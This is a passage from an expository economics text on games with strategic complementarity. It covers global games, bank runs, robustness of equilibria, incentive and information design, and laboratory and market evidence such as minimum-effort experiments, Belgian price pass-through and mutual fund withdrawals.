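The shape of the network also affects what players can infer about their neighbours. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* by Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), a risky action pays off only if conditions are good and all of a player's neighbours choose it too. Each player receives a noisy signal about the conditions and sees the signals of everyone within r steps in the network. When r is large, every player is almost certain about the conditions.

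On a line, each neighbour sees one signal that the player can't, however large r is, so the player has some doubt about what the neighbour will do. The neighbour has the same doubt about the next person. If players need enough confidence to take the risky action, these doubts accumulate along the line, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. On a grid, a neighbour sees 2r + 1 signals that the player can't. When r is large, the player can predict the proportion of favourable signals among them quite accurately, so there is an equilibrium in which players usually take the risk when conditions are good.

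Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, find that a line is a good network for a different problem. Their players want to match their neighbours and don't care which of two actions they match on, as when people choose a side of the road to drive on. Players can exchange messages within r steps but start without a shared convention.

On a line, people can form communities of 2r + 1 and let the person in the middle choose for everyone. Neighbours then mismatch only at the borders between communities, and there half the time. With r = 10, about 2.4% of neighbouring pairs mismatch. This works on any network that divides into communities with few links between them. On a large random network where people have several contacts each, any such division cuts many links. If r is fixed and the network is large enough, the share of mismatched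 pairs can't be made arbitrarily small, even if people follow instructions against their own interests.

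## Can it be predicted which equilibrium will be played?

When a game with strategic complementarity has several equilibria, the results so far give only the lowest and the highest. In the joint task, neither low nor high effort dominates the other, and each equilibrium persists once the players expect it.

Allowing for small mistakes doesn't settle which equilibrium will be played either. If Column means to choose low but picks high by accident 1% of the time, Row still does better with low. In other games, mistakes can remove equilibria. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* describes an auction in which one bidder values the item at 5 or less and the other at 7 or more. Bids of 5 and 6 form an equilibrium, but only because the first bidder is certain to lose. If the other bidder might bid 0 by accident, the first does better to bid 0 than to risk winning at 5.

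Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace the problem to two simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone knows the payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. The second is that in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. One line of later work gives the players slightly different information about payoffs, another looks for equilibria that survive any small doubt about payoffs, and a third studies how an outsider can use payments or information to leave only one equilibrium.

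### An investment game with noisy signals

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993, in which each player sees a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs. Suppose many people are deciding whether to invest. Investing pays θ + l − 1, where l is the share of the others who invest and θ measures how good conditions are. Not investing pays 0. If everybody knows θ, there are three cases.

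- Above 1, investing is best whatever the others do.
- Below 0, staying out is best whatever the others do.
- Between 0 and 1, everybody investing and nobody investing are both equilibria.

Now suppose each person sees only a signal x, which is θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before seeing x, they consider all values of θ equally likely, so after seeing it their best estimate of θ is x. Suppose the others invest only if their signals are above a cut-off k.

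1. Another person's signal differs from x by two errors, so someone who sees x expects it to be normally distributed around x with standard deviation √2σ.
2. The expected share of people who stay out is therefore Φ((k − x)/√2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
3. Investing pays θ minus the share who stay out, so its expected payoff is x − Φ((k − x)/√2σ).
4. This payoff rises with x, so the best response is also a cut-off. In a symmetric equilibrium, a person whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent. Since Φ(0) = ½, the cut-off is ½.

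Repeatedly removing dominated strategies rules out everything else. In the first round, people with signals below 0 stay out and people with signals above 1 invest. Someone with a signal slightly above 0 then knows that everyone with a signal below 0 will stay out, and so stays out too. With σ = 0.1, the range of signals for which both actions remain possible shrinks as follows.

| Round | Stay out below | Invest above |
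|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The limit is ½ for every σ. If some values of θ are more likely than others beforehand, the cut-off approaches ½ as the noise shrinks.

Even a tiny amount of noise can greatly change what players do. Suppose two players both see a signal of 0.4. If the noise is small enough, each is almost sure that θ is above 0.2, almost sure that the other is almost sure, and so on for as many steps as we like. Yet neither invests, because each thinks the other's signal is as likely to be lower as higher, and the other thinks the same about them. Repeating this reasoning enough times leads to signals so low that a player stays out whatever the other does.

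### A shortcut

A person whose signal is exactly at the cut-off has no idea how it ranks among the others' signals, so to them every value of l from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Morris and Shin show that, as a result, when a game has two actions and many identical players and the noise is small, players choose the action that would be best if l were equally likely to take any value. In the investment game, the average of l is then ½, so investing pays θ − ½ on average.

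We can apply the rule to the effort game in a very large workshop where effort is either 0 or 1. Choosing 1 instead of 0 gains a player t + 3l² − 2l³ − ½, where l is the share who work. (A negative t is a tax on effort.) If everyone knows t, everyone working and no one working are both equilibria for any t between −½ and ½. The average of 3l² − 2l³ over all values of l from 0 to 1 is ½, so the average gain is t. With slightly noisy signals of t, people therefore work if t is above 0 and don't if it is below.

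The equilibrium that remains may not be the better one. If t = −0.1 and the pure spillover b is 0, nobody works, although each player would get 0.4 if everybody did. If t = 0.1 and b = −2, everybody works and gets −1.4, although each player would get 0 if nobody worked.

Talking beforehand may help players coordinate. Morris and Shin describe a two-player version of the investment game in which each player also gets δ if the other invests, a pure spillover. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both players report their signals truthfully and invest whenever they expect this to benefit both. If δ is positive, each player wants the other to invest even when not investing themselves, so they can't rely on each other's reports.

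### Why complementarity matters

The elimination argument requires that the gain from investing never falls as more people invest. So to find out whether someone might invest, we need to check only the case where the others invest whenever that hasn't yet been ruled out.

Vives and Vravosinos describe a more general result by Van Zandt and Vives (2007). Suppose that actions are strategic complements, and that players with higher signals gain more from higher actions and expect the others to have higher signals. Then there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and in both of them players with higher signals choose actions at least as high as those of players with lower signals. With two actions, this means that each player takes the higher action when their signal is above a cut-off and the lower action when it is below. The investment game has only one such equilibrium cut-off, so its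 largest and smallest equilibria are the same.

Vives (2005) adds that there is a unique equilibrium only if the complementarities are not too strong, which is the one-for-one condition again. If everyone saw θ exactly, a player's best cut-off would equal the others' cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1, so every such cut-off would be an equilibrium. With noise, the best cut-off rises by less than one for each unit rise in the others' cut-off, and by about 0.74 at the equilibrium when σ = 0.1. According to Vives and Vravosinos, a later result by Mathevet extends this reasoning to players who start from different beliefs. It bounds how far apart any two rationalizable strategies can be, and the bound shrinks to zero as the noise in a global game vanishes.

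### Bank runs

In Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's model of bank runs, a bank invests its customers' deposits but lets them withdraw early. If everyone else withdraws, the bank runs out of money, so each depositor wants to withdraw too. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner added noisy signals about the bank's investments to the model.

In a simplified version, no depositor needs to withdraw early, and each cares only about the average amount they get. Each has deposited 1 and can withdraw 1.1 early. The bank can pay this to at most about 91% of depositors. If more than that withdraw, they share the bank's money and those who wait get nothing. Otherwise, those who wait share what is left, multiplied by the return R on the investments. If everyone waits, each gets R.

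If R is known and above 1.1, everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria. To apply the rule, suppose that the share of depositors who wait is equally likely to take any value. Withdrawing then pays 1.095 on average and waiting pays 0.760R, so depositors withdraw unless R is above 1.44. When R is 1.3, they all withdraw and get 1 each, although each would get 1.3 if they all waited.

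| Early payment | Waiting is an equilibrium with known returns above | Depositors run with noisy signals below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.44 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.84 |

A bank that promises more to people who need their money early therefore makes runs more likely. Depositors still run because they fear that others will, but runs now happen when returns are low instead of at random.

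The bank game doesn't have complementarity everywhere, because once the bank has run out of money, further withdrawals reduce what each withdrawer gets and so the gain from withdrawing. But that gain changes sign only once as more people wait, which is a form of single crossing. Goldstein and Pauzner use this to prove that the equilibrium is unique when the noise is uniformly distributed. Morris and Shin show that there is one cut-off equilibrium under a wider class of noise distributions, but they don't know whether other kinds of equilibria exist in that case.

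Morris and Shin apply the same method to lenders who must decide whether to renew a loan. Suppose a project succeeds if the share of lenders who refuse to renew is below θ. A lender who refuses keeps collateral worth a fraction κ of the loan. If every share is equally likely, the chance of success is θ, so lenders renew only if θ is above κ. Better collateral gives lenders more when the project fails but also makes failure more common.

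### Does the form of the noise matter?

In 2003, David Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games with many players and many actions. Their result requires that players' gains from higher actions rise with others' actions and with θ, and that very high or low values of θ make the highest or lowest action dominant. But in one of their examples, which has two players and four actions, the equilibrium that remains depends on the distribution of the noise. Morris and Shin also cite a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on whose signals are more accurate. An economist who doesn't know the form of the noise can't make a prediction in such cases.

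The form of the noise has no effect in many common games, such as those with two players and two actions, any number of identical players with two actions, or two identical players with three actions. Morris and Shin check a case with three players and two actions in which two of the players have far more accurate signals than the third. The payoff from the high action is θ if both others choose it, θ − z if one does, and θ − 1 if neither does, where z is between 0 and 1. All three players end up with the cut-off (1 + z)/3, as the rule predicts.

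### When public information brings several equilibria back

Public information is a more serious difficulty. Suppose everyone in the investment game sees the same forecast of θ, with a standard deviation of τ, before they receive their private signals. Each person combines the two into one estimate of θ. Morris and Shin prove that there is a single equilibrium for every forecast if and only if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

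| Standard deviation of the public forecast | Standard deviation of private signals | Equilibrium cut-offs when the forecast is ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0, 0.5 and about 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

A more precise public forecast brings back several equilibria because people can use it to coordinate, and more precise private signals remove them again. With general payoffs, a sufficient condition for a single equilibrium also depends on how strong the complementarity is. If the others' actions affect a player's gain half as much, the condition allows σ²/τ⁴ to be four times as large.

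Market prices can weaken this reply. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* lists the objection that people's interactions often produce public information, especially through prices. When traders have better private information, prices usually become more informative too, so private signals may not keep their advantage over public information.

Public information matters even when there is only one equilibrium. In the first row of the table, if the forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Someone who is still optimistic after combining the forecast with their own signal may stay out, because they know that everyone else has seen the bad forecast.

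### Equilibria that survive any small doubt

Global games add one kind of doubt about payoffs. In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed a stricter test, which counts an equilibrium as robust if it survives every kind of small doubt. Whenever players are very likely to know that their payoffs are those of the original game, the game with doubt must have an equilibrium in which they almost always choose the same actions as in the original equilibrium. If a global game leaves only one equilibrium and the original game has a robust one, players choose the robust one whatever the form of the noise.

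*Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) gives a criterion for robustness in supermodular games where each player has two actions. Suppose Ann and Bo each decide whether to work on a project. The table shows each person's gain from working instead of not working.

| | If the other doesn't work | If the other works |
|---|---|---|
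| Ann | −1 | 4 |
| Bo | −6 | 2 |

Both working and neither working are equilibria. To test whether both working is robust, we look for a monotone potential, a function that gives each outcome a score. When a player switches to working, the score can rise by at most the player's gain times a positive weight fixed for that player. Both working is robust if it has the highest score under such a function.

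With a weight of 8 for Ann and 5 for Bo, the following scores meet the condition.

| | Bo doesn't work | Bo works |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't work | 0 | −30 |
| Ann works | −8 | 2 |

For example, when Ann starts working alone, multiplying her gain of −1 by 8 lowers the score from 0 to −8. When Bo joins her, multiplying his gain of 2 by 5 raises the score to 2. This is the highest score, so both working is robust.

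Now suppose Bo loses 10 instead of 6 by working alone. With weights of 12 and 5, both working scores −2 and neither working still scores 0, which is now the highest score. Neither working is therefore robust, even though the payoffs from working together are the same. With two players, the criterion reduces to comparing two products. Both working is robust if the product of the players' gains from joining the other is larger than the product of their losses from working alone. The gains multiply to 4 × 2 = 8, and the losses multiply to 1 × 6 = 6 in the original game and 1 × 10 = 10 in this one.

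*Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama 2023) explains why the highest score protects an equilibrium. Suppose that in a few unusual cases somebody never works, and that others stop working in response. Each person who responds must expect to gain from stopping, and the weighted sum of these gains can't exceed the resulting change in the score. But moving away from the highest-scoring outcome lowers the score, and only the unusual cases can offset this loss. The response can therefore spread only to a limited number of other cases.

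In the original game, Ann works if she thinks there is at least a 20% chance that Bo will, and Bo works if he thinks there is at least a 75% chance that Ann will. There is then an equilibrium in which the probability that at least one of them doesn't work is at most (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.75) = 16 times the probability that payoffs are unusual. If payoffs are unusual one time in a thousand, both work at least 98.4% of the time in that equilibrium.

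The 2020 result excludes games with exact ties in payoffs. *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) removes this restriction for the two extreme outcomes, where everyone chooses the same action. It also gives a three-player game in which an outcome between the extremes is robust but has no monotone potential. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) extends the approach to games where players already have private information. A monotone potential is again sufficient for robustness, but whether it is also necessary is an open question.

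Scores can also pick out an equilibrium when there are more than two actions. In Bryant's model, where every common effort from 0 to ½ is an equilibrium, the score is the smallest effort minus the sum of everyone's squared efforts. If n players all choose e, the score is e − ne², which is highest at e = 1/(2n). Morris and Shin report that this is the equilibrium that remains in a global game. Two players would each choose ¼ and ten players would each choose 0.05, although in both cases everyone would be better off if all chose ½.

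### Paying people in sequence

An employer who wants a particular equilibrium may be able to bring it about by paying the workers. Take five workers in the effort game with t = 0 and possible efforts of 0 and 1. Without any payment, everyone working is an equilibrium, but so is nobody working. To remove the equilibrium in which nobody works, the employer can put the workers in order and pay each one just enough to work even if only those earlier in the order do.

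| Position | Gain from working if only those earlier work | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | Just above 0 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

With a bonus slightly above 0.50, the first worker will work whatever the others do. The second knows this, so a bonus slightly above 0.34 is enough, and so on down the order. The total cost is about 0.84. Ilya Segal studied such "divide and conquer" contracts in 2003, and Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that the cheapest way to guarantee effort may be to pay identical workers different amounts. Workers later in the order need smaller bonuses because they can count on more colleagues working, and complementarity makes work more attractive to them. If the employer had to offer everyone the same public bonus, it would need to be above 0.50 each, or more than 2.50 in total.

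The employer can avoid unequal pay by making bonuses depend on what everyone does. For example, it could promise a tiny bonus to everyone who works, and also promise to cover their loss if too few others work. Everyone then works, and the employer pays only the tiny bonuses. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind by Novikov and Tsvetkov, and notes that the employer must observe every worker's action. In Winter's model, the employer knows less. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) examines, in a related model, how the employer's profit depends on the largest allowed ratio between workers' payments, but it requires only that the chosen efforts be an equilibrium, not the only one.

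Marina Halac, Elliot Lipnowski and Daniel Rappoport found a cheaper solution in 2021, in which the employer makes private offers and doesn't tell workers their positions. In our example, if a worker is equally likely to be in any position, the gains in the table average 0, so any small bonus is enough. The same calculation gave a cut-off of t = 0 in the large workshop.

For this to work, something must start the chain. The employer could secretly draw a starting number, 0 or higher, from a very wide range and put the workers in a random order. Each worker privately learns the sum of the starting number and their position in that order.

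1. Workers with numbers from 1 to 4 get a bonus above 0.50, so they work whatever the others do. Everyone else gets a tiny bonus.
2. A worker with number 5 is about equally likely to be in any position. Colleagues earlier in the order have lower numbers, so they work. The expected gain is at least about 0, and the tiny bonus tips the balance.
3. A worker with number 6 can then rely on those with numbers up to 5, and so on.

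The employer rarely has to pay a large bonus, because the starting number is usually high. The employer also treats identical workers the same, and Halac and colleagues show that discriminating between them would cost more. The scheme fails if the workers compare numbers, because they would usually find that nobody has a large bonus, so it would again be an equilibrium for nobody to work.

### Choosing what players know

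Sometimes an outsider can't change the payoffs but can choose what information players receive. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study which outcomes such an outsider can guarantee if the players always play the lowest equilibrium. Their main condition, sequential obedience, requires an order of players, possibly random, in which each is willing to choose the high action while expecting only those earlier in the order to do so. The private bonuses above meet this condition.

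In their example, investing costs 7 for player 1 and 8 for player 2. A player who invests gets 3 if the other also invests, plus 9 if conditions are good. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and only the outsider knows which. The outsider wants as many players as possible to invest.

If the outsider could also choose the equilibrium, the best plan would be to always advise player 1 to invest. Player 2 would get the same advice whenever conditions are good and 80% of the time when they are bad. On average, 1.9 players would invest. But it is also an equilibrium for both players to ignore the advice and stay out.

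To guarantee investment, the outsider must give good news whenever conditions are good, but only half the time when they are bad. After good news, conditions are good with probability ⅔.

| Average gain from investing after good news | If the other doesn't invest | If the other invests |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 | −2 | 1 |

The product of the gains and the product of the losses are both 2, so this is exactly the limit of robustness. If player 1 comes first in the order ⅔ of the time, player 1's expected gain is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0, and player 2's is ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1 = 0. The outsider can make both expected gains positive by giving good news slightly less often in bad conditions. Private numbers then start the chain as they did for the workers, except that a player with one of the lowest numbers is nearly certain that conditions are good instead of being offered a large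 bonus. In the only equilibrium, slightly fewer than 1.5 players invest on average.

Both players always make the same choice under this plan, even though their costs differ. Morris and colleagues prove that such a plan is optimal in games with a potential, provided that the players aren't too different and the outsider doesn't prefer mixed outcomes.

The gap between 1.9 and 1.5 arises because the outsider sends information only once and must guard against the worst equilibrium. *Informational Puts* (2024) shows that the gap can disappear if the outsider can release information over time. The outsider can then take any path of total activity that is possible in some equilibrium, including the highest, and make it the only equilibrium path.

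## What do experiments and market data show?

The predictions so far assume that players know their payoffs and respond to them correctly. In a laboratory experiment, researchers know whether the game has complementarity and where its equilibria are, because they set the payoffs and pay participants accordingly. With market data, they have to infer both from behaviour.

### Do groups reach the best equilibrium?

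The best-known test comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They used a version of Bryant's model, in which output depends on the smallest effort. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design and the results. Students chose an effort from 1 to 7, and in each round a player earned, in dollars,

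0.60 + 0.20 × (the group's smallest effort) − 0.10 × (the player's own effort).

As in Bryant's model, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. But a player who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1. After each round, the players learned the group's smallest effort.

In groups of 14 to 16, efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of players had reached an effort of 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84% of players chose 7 straight away, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. After the cost returned, 84% were back at 1 within five rounds.

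The same people did much better in pairs. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend.

A short calculation suggests why group size matters. Suppose a player considers only efforts of 1 and 7, and thinks each other player will independently choose 7 with probability p. Choosing 7 is better if the chance that all the others choose it is more than half. That requires p to be above 50% with one partner and above about 95% in a group of 15.

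The scores used to select an equilibrium in Bryant's model support the same conclusion. Here the score is 0.20 times the smallest effort minus 0.10 times the total effort. If n players all choose e, it equals 0.10 × (2 − n) × e. With three or more players, the score is highest when everyone chooses an effort of 1. With two players, every common effort has the same score.

The Pareto ranking of the equilibria therefore doesn't predict which one a large group will play. The bounds don't either, because the smallest equilibrium is 1 and the largest is 7, so they don't exclude any effort level.

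Groups don't always end at the worst equilibrium. In another game, played in groups of nine, players earned more when their group's median effort was higher and when their own effort was close to it. With three minor exceptions, every group settled within five or ten rounds on the median of its first round. A group that started with a median of 4 would stay there, and each player would earn $1.00 per round instead of the $1.30 possible at the best equilibrium. Early play had a lasting effect only in the median game, because one player can pull down the minimum of a large group but can't move its median far.

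### Does complementarity help people learn an equilibrium?

If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, every adaptive learning process converges to it. Chen and Gazzale tested this with 324 students at the University of Michigan in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria*. They used a game where one parameter determines whether there is complementarity.

In the game, a producer's output harms a neighbour. The producer names the price p₁ that the neighbour will receive for each unit produced. At the same time, the neighbour names the price p₂ that the producer will pay for each unit. Each also pays a penalty proportional to (p₁ − p₂)². The producer then chooses how much to make. In equilibrium both prices are 16, whatever the size of the penalties.

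The producer's best price always equals the neighbour's price. If β is the weight on the neighbour's penalty, the neighbour's best price changes by (β − 20)/(β + 40) when the producer's price rises by 1, so the game has complementarity only if β is at least 20. The students played 60 rounds, with a new random partner each time. The table gives the share of prices within 1 of the equilibrium in the last 20 rounds.

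| Weight β | Slope of neighbour's best response | Producers within 1 | Neighbours within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 0 | 48% | 58% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 44% | 65% |

Play was much closer to equilibrium with complementarity than with β = 0. But it was as close at β = 18 as at the threshold, β = 20, and β = 40 wasn't significantly better. This is probably because the neighbour hardly responds to the producer's price at β = 18, which makes the game almost the same as at the threshold. Being near the threshold was enough in this game, although the theorem doesn't cover games just below it.

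In theory, prices can converge without complementarity. If both players always best respond to the other's last price, the distance from equilibrium halves every two rounds even when β = 0. The students didn't follow this rule closely, since 70% of their prices were still more than 1 away from equilibrium after 40 rounds. Besides increasing complementarity, raising β from 0 to 20 increases the neighbour's loss for setting a price 1 away from the best response, from 40 points to 60, so stronger incentives may explain part of the improvement. Even with complementarity, at least a third of neighbours' prices were more than 1 away from equilibrium, so the theorem describes where prices tend to go better than where they are after an hour and a half.

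### Do cut-offs match the global-game prediction?

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, had groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona choose between a safe payoff T and a risky action that paid Y if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. The number needed was (80 − Y)/4 in most sessions, so a higher Y made success both more valuable and easier. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in others each person saw a private signal within 10 of Y.

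When everyone knows Y, the group can have any cut-off from T to 76 in equilibrium, and the lowest is best for the players. The global-game cut-off is the lowest Y at which the risky action pays more on average than the safe one, for a player who thinks that any number of the other 14, from none to all, is equally likely to take the risk. When T = 20, this cut-off is 44. At Y = 44, success needs nine people, so at least eight of the others must take the risk. The player gives this a probability of 7/15, so the risky action pays 44 × 7/15 = 20.5 on average. Below 44, success needs at least ten people, and the risky action pays less than 20 on average.

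| | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium cut-offs with public information | 20 to 76 | 50 to 76 |
| Global-game cut-off as noise vanishes | 44 | 64 |
| Average cut-off in sessions with public information | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Predicted cut-off with the private signals used | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Average cut-off in sessions with private signals | 42.0 | 57.0 |

About 92% of inexperienced students' choices in a round fitted a cut-off that avoided dominated actions. Average cut-offs were inside the equilibrium bounds, but those bounds were wide. The prediction for private signals was accurate when T = 20 but much too high when T = 50. With public information, people took the risk more often than the global-game cut-off implies, which brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

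The predictions were more accurate about the direction in which cut-offs changed than about their levels. Cut-offs rose with the safe payoff, T, as predicted. In a few sessions, the risky action needed fewer people to succeed, and cut-offs then fell by about 12 when T = 20 but changed by less than 2 when T = 50. The global-game cut-off also falls more when T = 20, by 11 compared with 4 when T = 50.

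Cut-offs varied about as much between groups with public information as between groups with private signals, even though theory allows many equilibria when everyone sees Y. In 24 of 26 cases with public information, a single value of Y separated the failures from the successes. Earlier play did affect cut-offs. When T = 20, they were about 5 lower in groups that had already played with T = 50 than in groups that hadn't. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), draws the same conclusions about the levels and the directions.

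Heinemann and colleagues found that players with public information behaved as if each expected every other player to take the risk with a probability of about two thirds. The researchers chose this number after seeing the data, so it still needs a test on new data.

### Complements against substitutes

Potters and Suetens had 110 students play one of the four games described in the first section, in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each player earned about 28 points per round in the only equilibrium, and could earn about 42 if both moved 11.5 away from it in the direction that helped the other. Pairs' average actions scored 0.45 with complements and 0.20 with substitutes, on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is the best joint choice. The sign of the spillover made no significant difference.

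One reason is that a best-responding player moves in the same direction as a cooperative partner with complements but in the opposite direction with substitutes. If the partner moves 11.5 from the equilibrium, the best response moves about 3.5 in either case, so the pair's score is 0.65 with complements and 0.35 with substitutes.

This fits the scores of the pairs that never settled on full cooperation, which were 0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes. The other 22 pairs reached full cooperation and kept it up until the last few rounds. They were split evenly between the two games, but pairs with complements took 7 rounds on average to reach full cooperation, while pairs with substitutes took 14.

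In all four games, repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves only the equilibrium, but play didn't converge to it. The learning theorem assumes that players respond to past play and doesn't cover people who cooperate now to influence what their partner does later. Cooperation fell sharply in the last round, which suggests that many players had this motive.

Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021), in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, complicate the result by using the same kind of game without fixing the last round in advance. Players cooperated more at first with substitutes because cooperating was less risky, since a partner who doesn't cooperate in return does less damage than with complements. This lead disappeared in later rounds because players with complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves. In another experiment,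 Potters and Suetens found that stronger incentives made people best respond more often when the best-response curve was fairly flat, but cooperate more when the curve also became steeper.

Complementarity can also slow adjustment. In a 2008 experiment by Fehr and Tyran, prices took longer to adjust to an economic shock with complements than with substitutes, according to Potters and Suetens. That game had an efficient equilibrium, so cooperation couldn't explain the delay.

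The multiplier may be one reason. Suppose a shock raises everyone's best price by 1 before others respond, but half of a large group keep their old price for a while. If the best response has a slope of ½, the people who adjust raise their price by 1.33, so the average rises by 0.67, a third of its eventual rise of 2. If the slope is −½, the average rises by 0.4, which is 60% of its eventual rise of 0.67.

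### Why similar behaviour is not enough

Outside the laboratory, a researcher often sees only that people who are close to one another act alike. Suppose we visit many workshops, and everyone chooses effort 0 in half of them and effort 1 in the rest. The effort game with t = 0 can explain this, because 0 and 1 are both equilibria.

If effort is 0 in half of the workshops and 1 in the others, a model without complementarity can explain the data as well as a model with it. When a player's payoff from effort x is just xt − x²/2, the best effort is t, so the data would look the same if t were 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The workshops with a high t might have better tools (a shared shock), or people who like to work hard might have chosen to work together (selection).

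To tell these explanations apart, we need something that changes one person's reasons to work without changing the others'. When Ann's private benefit rose by 0.01 in a workshop of five with t = 0.05, her effort rose by 0.0104 and each colleague's by 0.0012. The average effort that each colleague faced therefore rose by

(0.0104 + 3 × 0.0012)/4 = 0.0035.

The slope of the best response is 0.0012 / 0.0035, or 0.34. Without complementarity, the colleagues wouldn't have responded and the ratio would be 0. But if everyone's private benefit rises by the same amount, all efforts rise equally and the ratio is 1 with or without complementarity.

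### Rivals' prices in Belgium

Firms in an industry may raise their prices together because they respond to one another or because their costs have all gone up. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2018), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices*, separate these two causes using data on Belgian manufacturers from 1995 to 2007. They estimate how the yearly percentage change in a firm's price depends on the change in its own marginal cost and the average change in its rivals' prices. The effect of rivals' prices is the slope of the firm's best response, measured in percentages.

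An ordinary regression would mislead because rivals also respond to the firm and accounting data measure marginal costs badly. Amiti and colleagues therefore use instruments, which are variables that shift a firm's costs or its rivals' prices but should have no other connection with its own price. Firms in the same industry buy inputs from different countries, so a foreign supplier's price increase may affect one firm and not another. The correlation between a firm's import-cost changes and those of its domestic rivals is only 0.27. The instruments for foreign rivals are exchange rates and the prices that exporters in other euro countries charge outside Belgium.

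| Estimate | Response to own cost | Response to rivals' prices |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, ordinary regression | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| All firms, instruments | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| All firms, instruments, responses set to sum to 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Fewer than 100 employees, instruments | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| 100 or more employees, instruments | 0.48 | 0.65 |

When rivals raise their prices by 10%, a typical firm raises its own by 4% to 5%, even if its own costs haven't changed. Small firms pass on changes in their own costs almost fully and don't respond to rivals. Large firms respond strongly, although the estimate for them has a standard error of about 0.18.

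The main risk is that an instrument has some other link to the firm's price. For instance, strong demand for a product could raise the prices of both the product and its inputs. Amiti and colleagues replaced or dropped the instruments one or two at a time, and the estimated response to rivals' prices stayed between 0.40 and 0.68.

These slopes are below 1, so they don't suggest several price equilibria, at least near the prices in the data. They do imply that prices adjust gradually. Suppose every firm passes on 60% of its own cost increase and 40% of its rivals' price increases. If all costs rise by 10%, prices rise by 6% at first, by a total of 8.4% after firms respond to those first increases, and eventually by the full 10%.

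The result is different when costs rise mainly for large firms. This happens when the currency falls, because large firms import more of their inputs. Their small rivals then have little reason to raise prices, so large firms limit their own increases and accept lower margins. Amiti and colleagues argue that this helps explain why exchange rates have a limited effect on domestic prices.

### Withdrawals from mutual funds

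The bank-run model has a counterpart in mutual funds, which Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010) study in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*. Investors who leave a fund receive the value of their shares at that day's closing prices. The fund often sells assets on later days to pay them, so the remaining investors bear most of the trading costs. This gives each investor a reason to leave if others are leaving.

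Chen and colleagues use other researchers' estimates to calculate this cost. Among US funds, monthly withdrawals reach 20% of assets in only about one month in twenty. Withdrawals on that scale would cost the remaining investors about 0.37% of their money. In one month in a hundred, withdrawals reach 37%, which would cost them about 0.76%. The loss should be larger in funds with illiquid assets, which are harder to sell quickly.

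Many investors may leave a fund at once simply because they have all seen the same bad news, so Chen and colleagues compare funds in which complementarity should be strong with funds in which it should be weak. Among US equity funds from 1995 to 2005, investors withdrew more after bad performance when the fund held illiquid assets. This difference disappeared in funds owned mostly by large investors, who have less reason to worry about what others do because they hold much of the fund themselves.

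They also test two other explanations. The first is that bad performance might last longer in illiquid funds, which would be a reason to leave whatever other investors did. They find no sign of this in funds without large outflows, or in closed-end funds, where investors can't withdraw. The second is that illiquid funds might attract more alert investors. But large investors react more strongly to bad performance in illiquid funds when the other investors are mainly small, and not when they are mainly large. This difference is hard to explain without some interaction between investors.

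This evidence supports the predicted direction, but it isn't an estimate of how much one investor responds to another's withdrawal. The comparison can't show that the fund's pricing rule is the only source of complementarity, because people who own illiquid assets directly may also want to sell before others push the price down.

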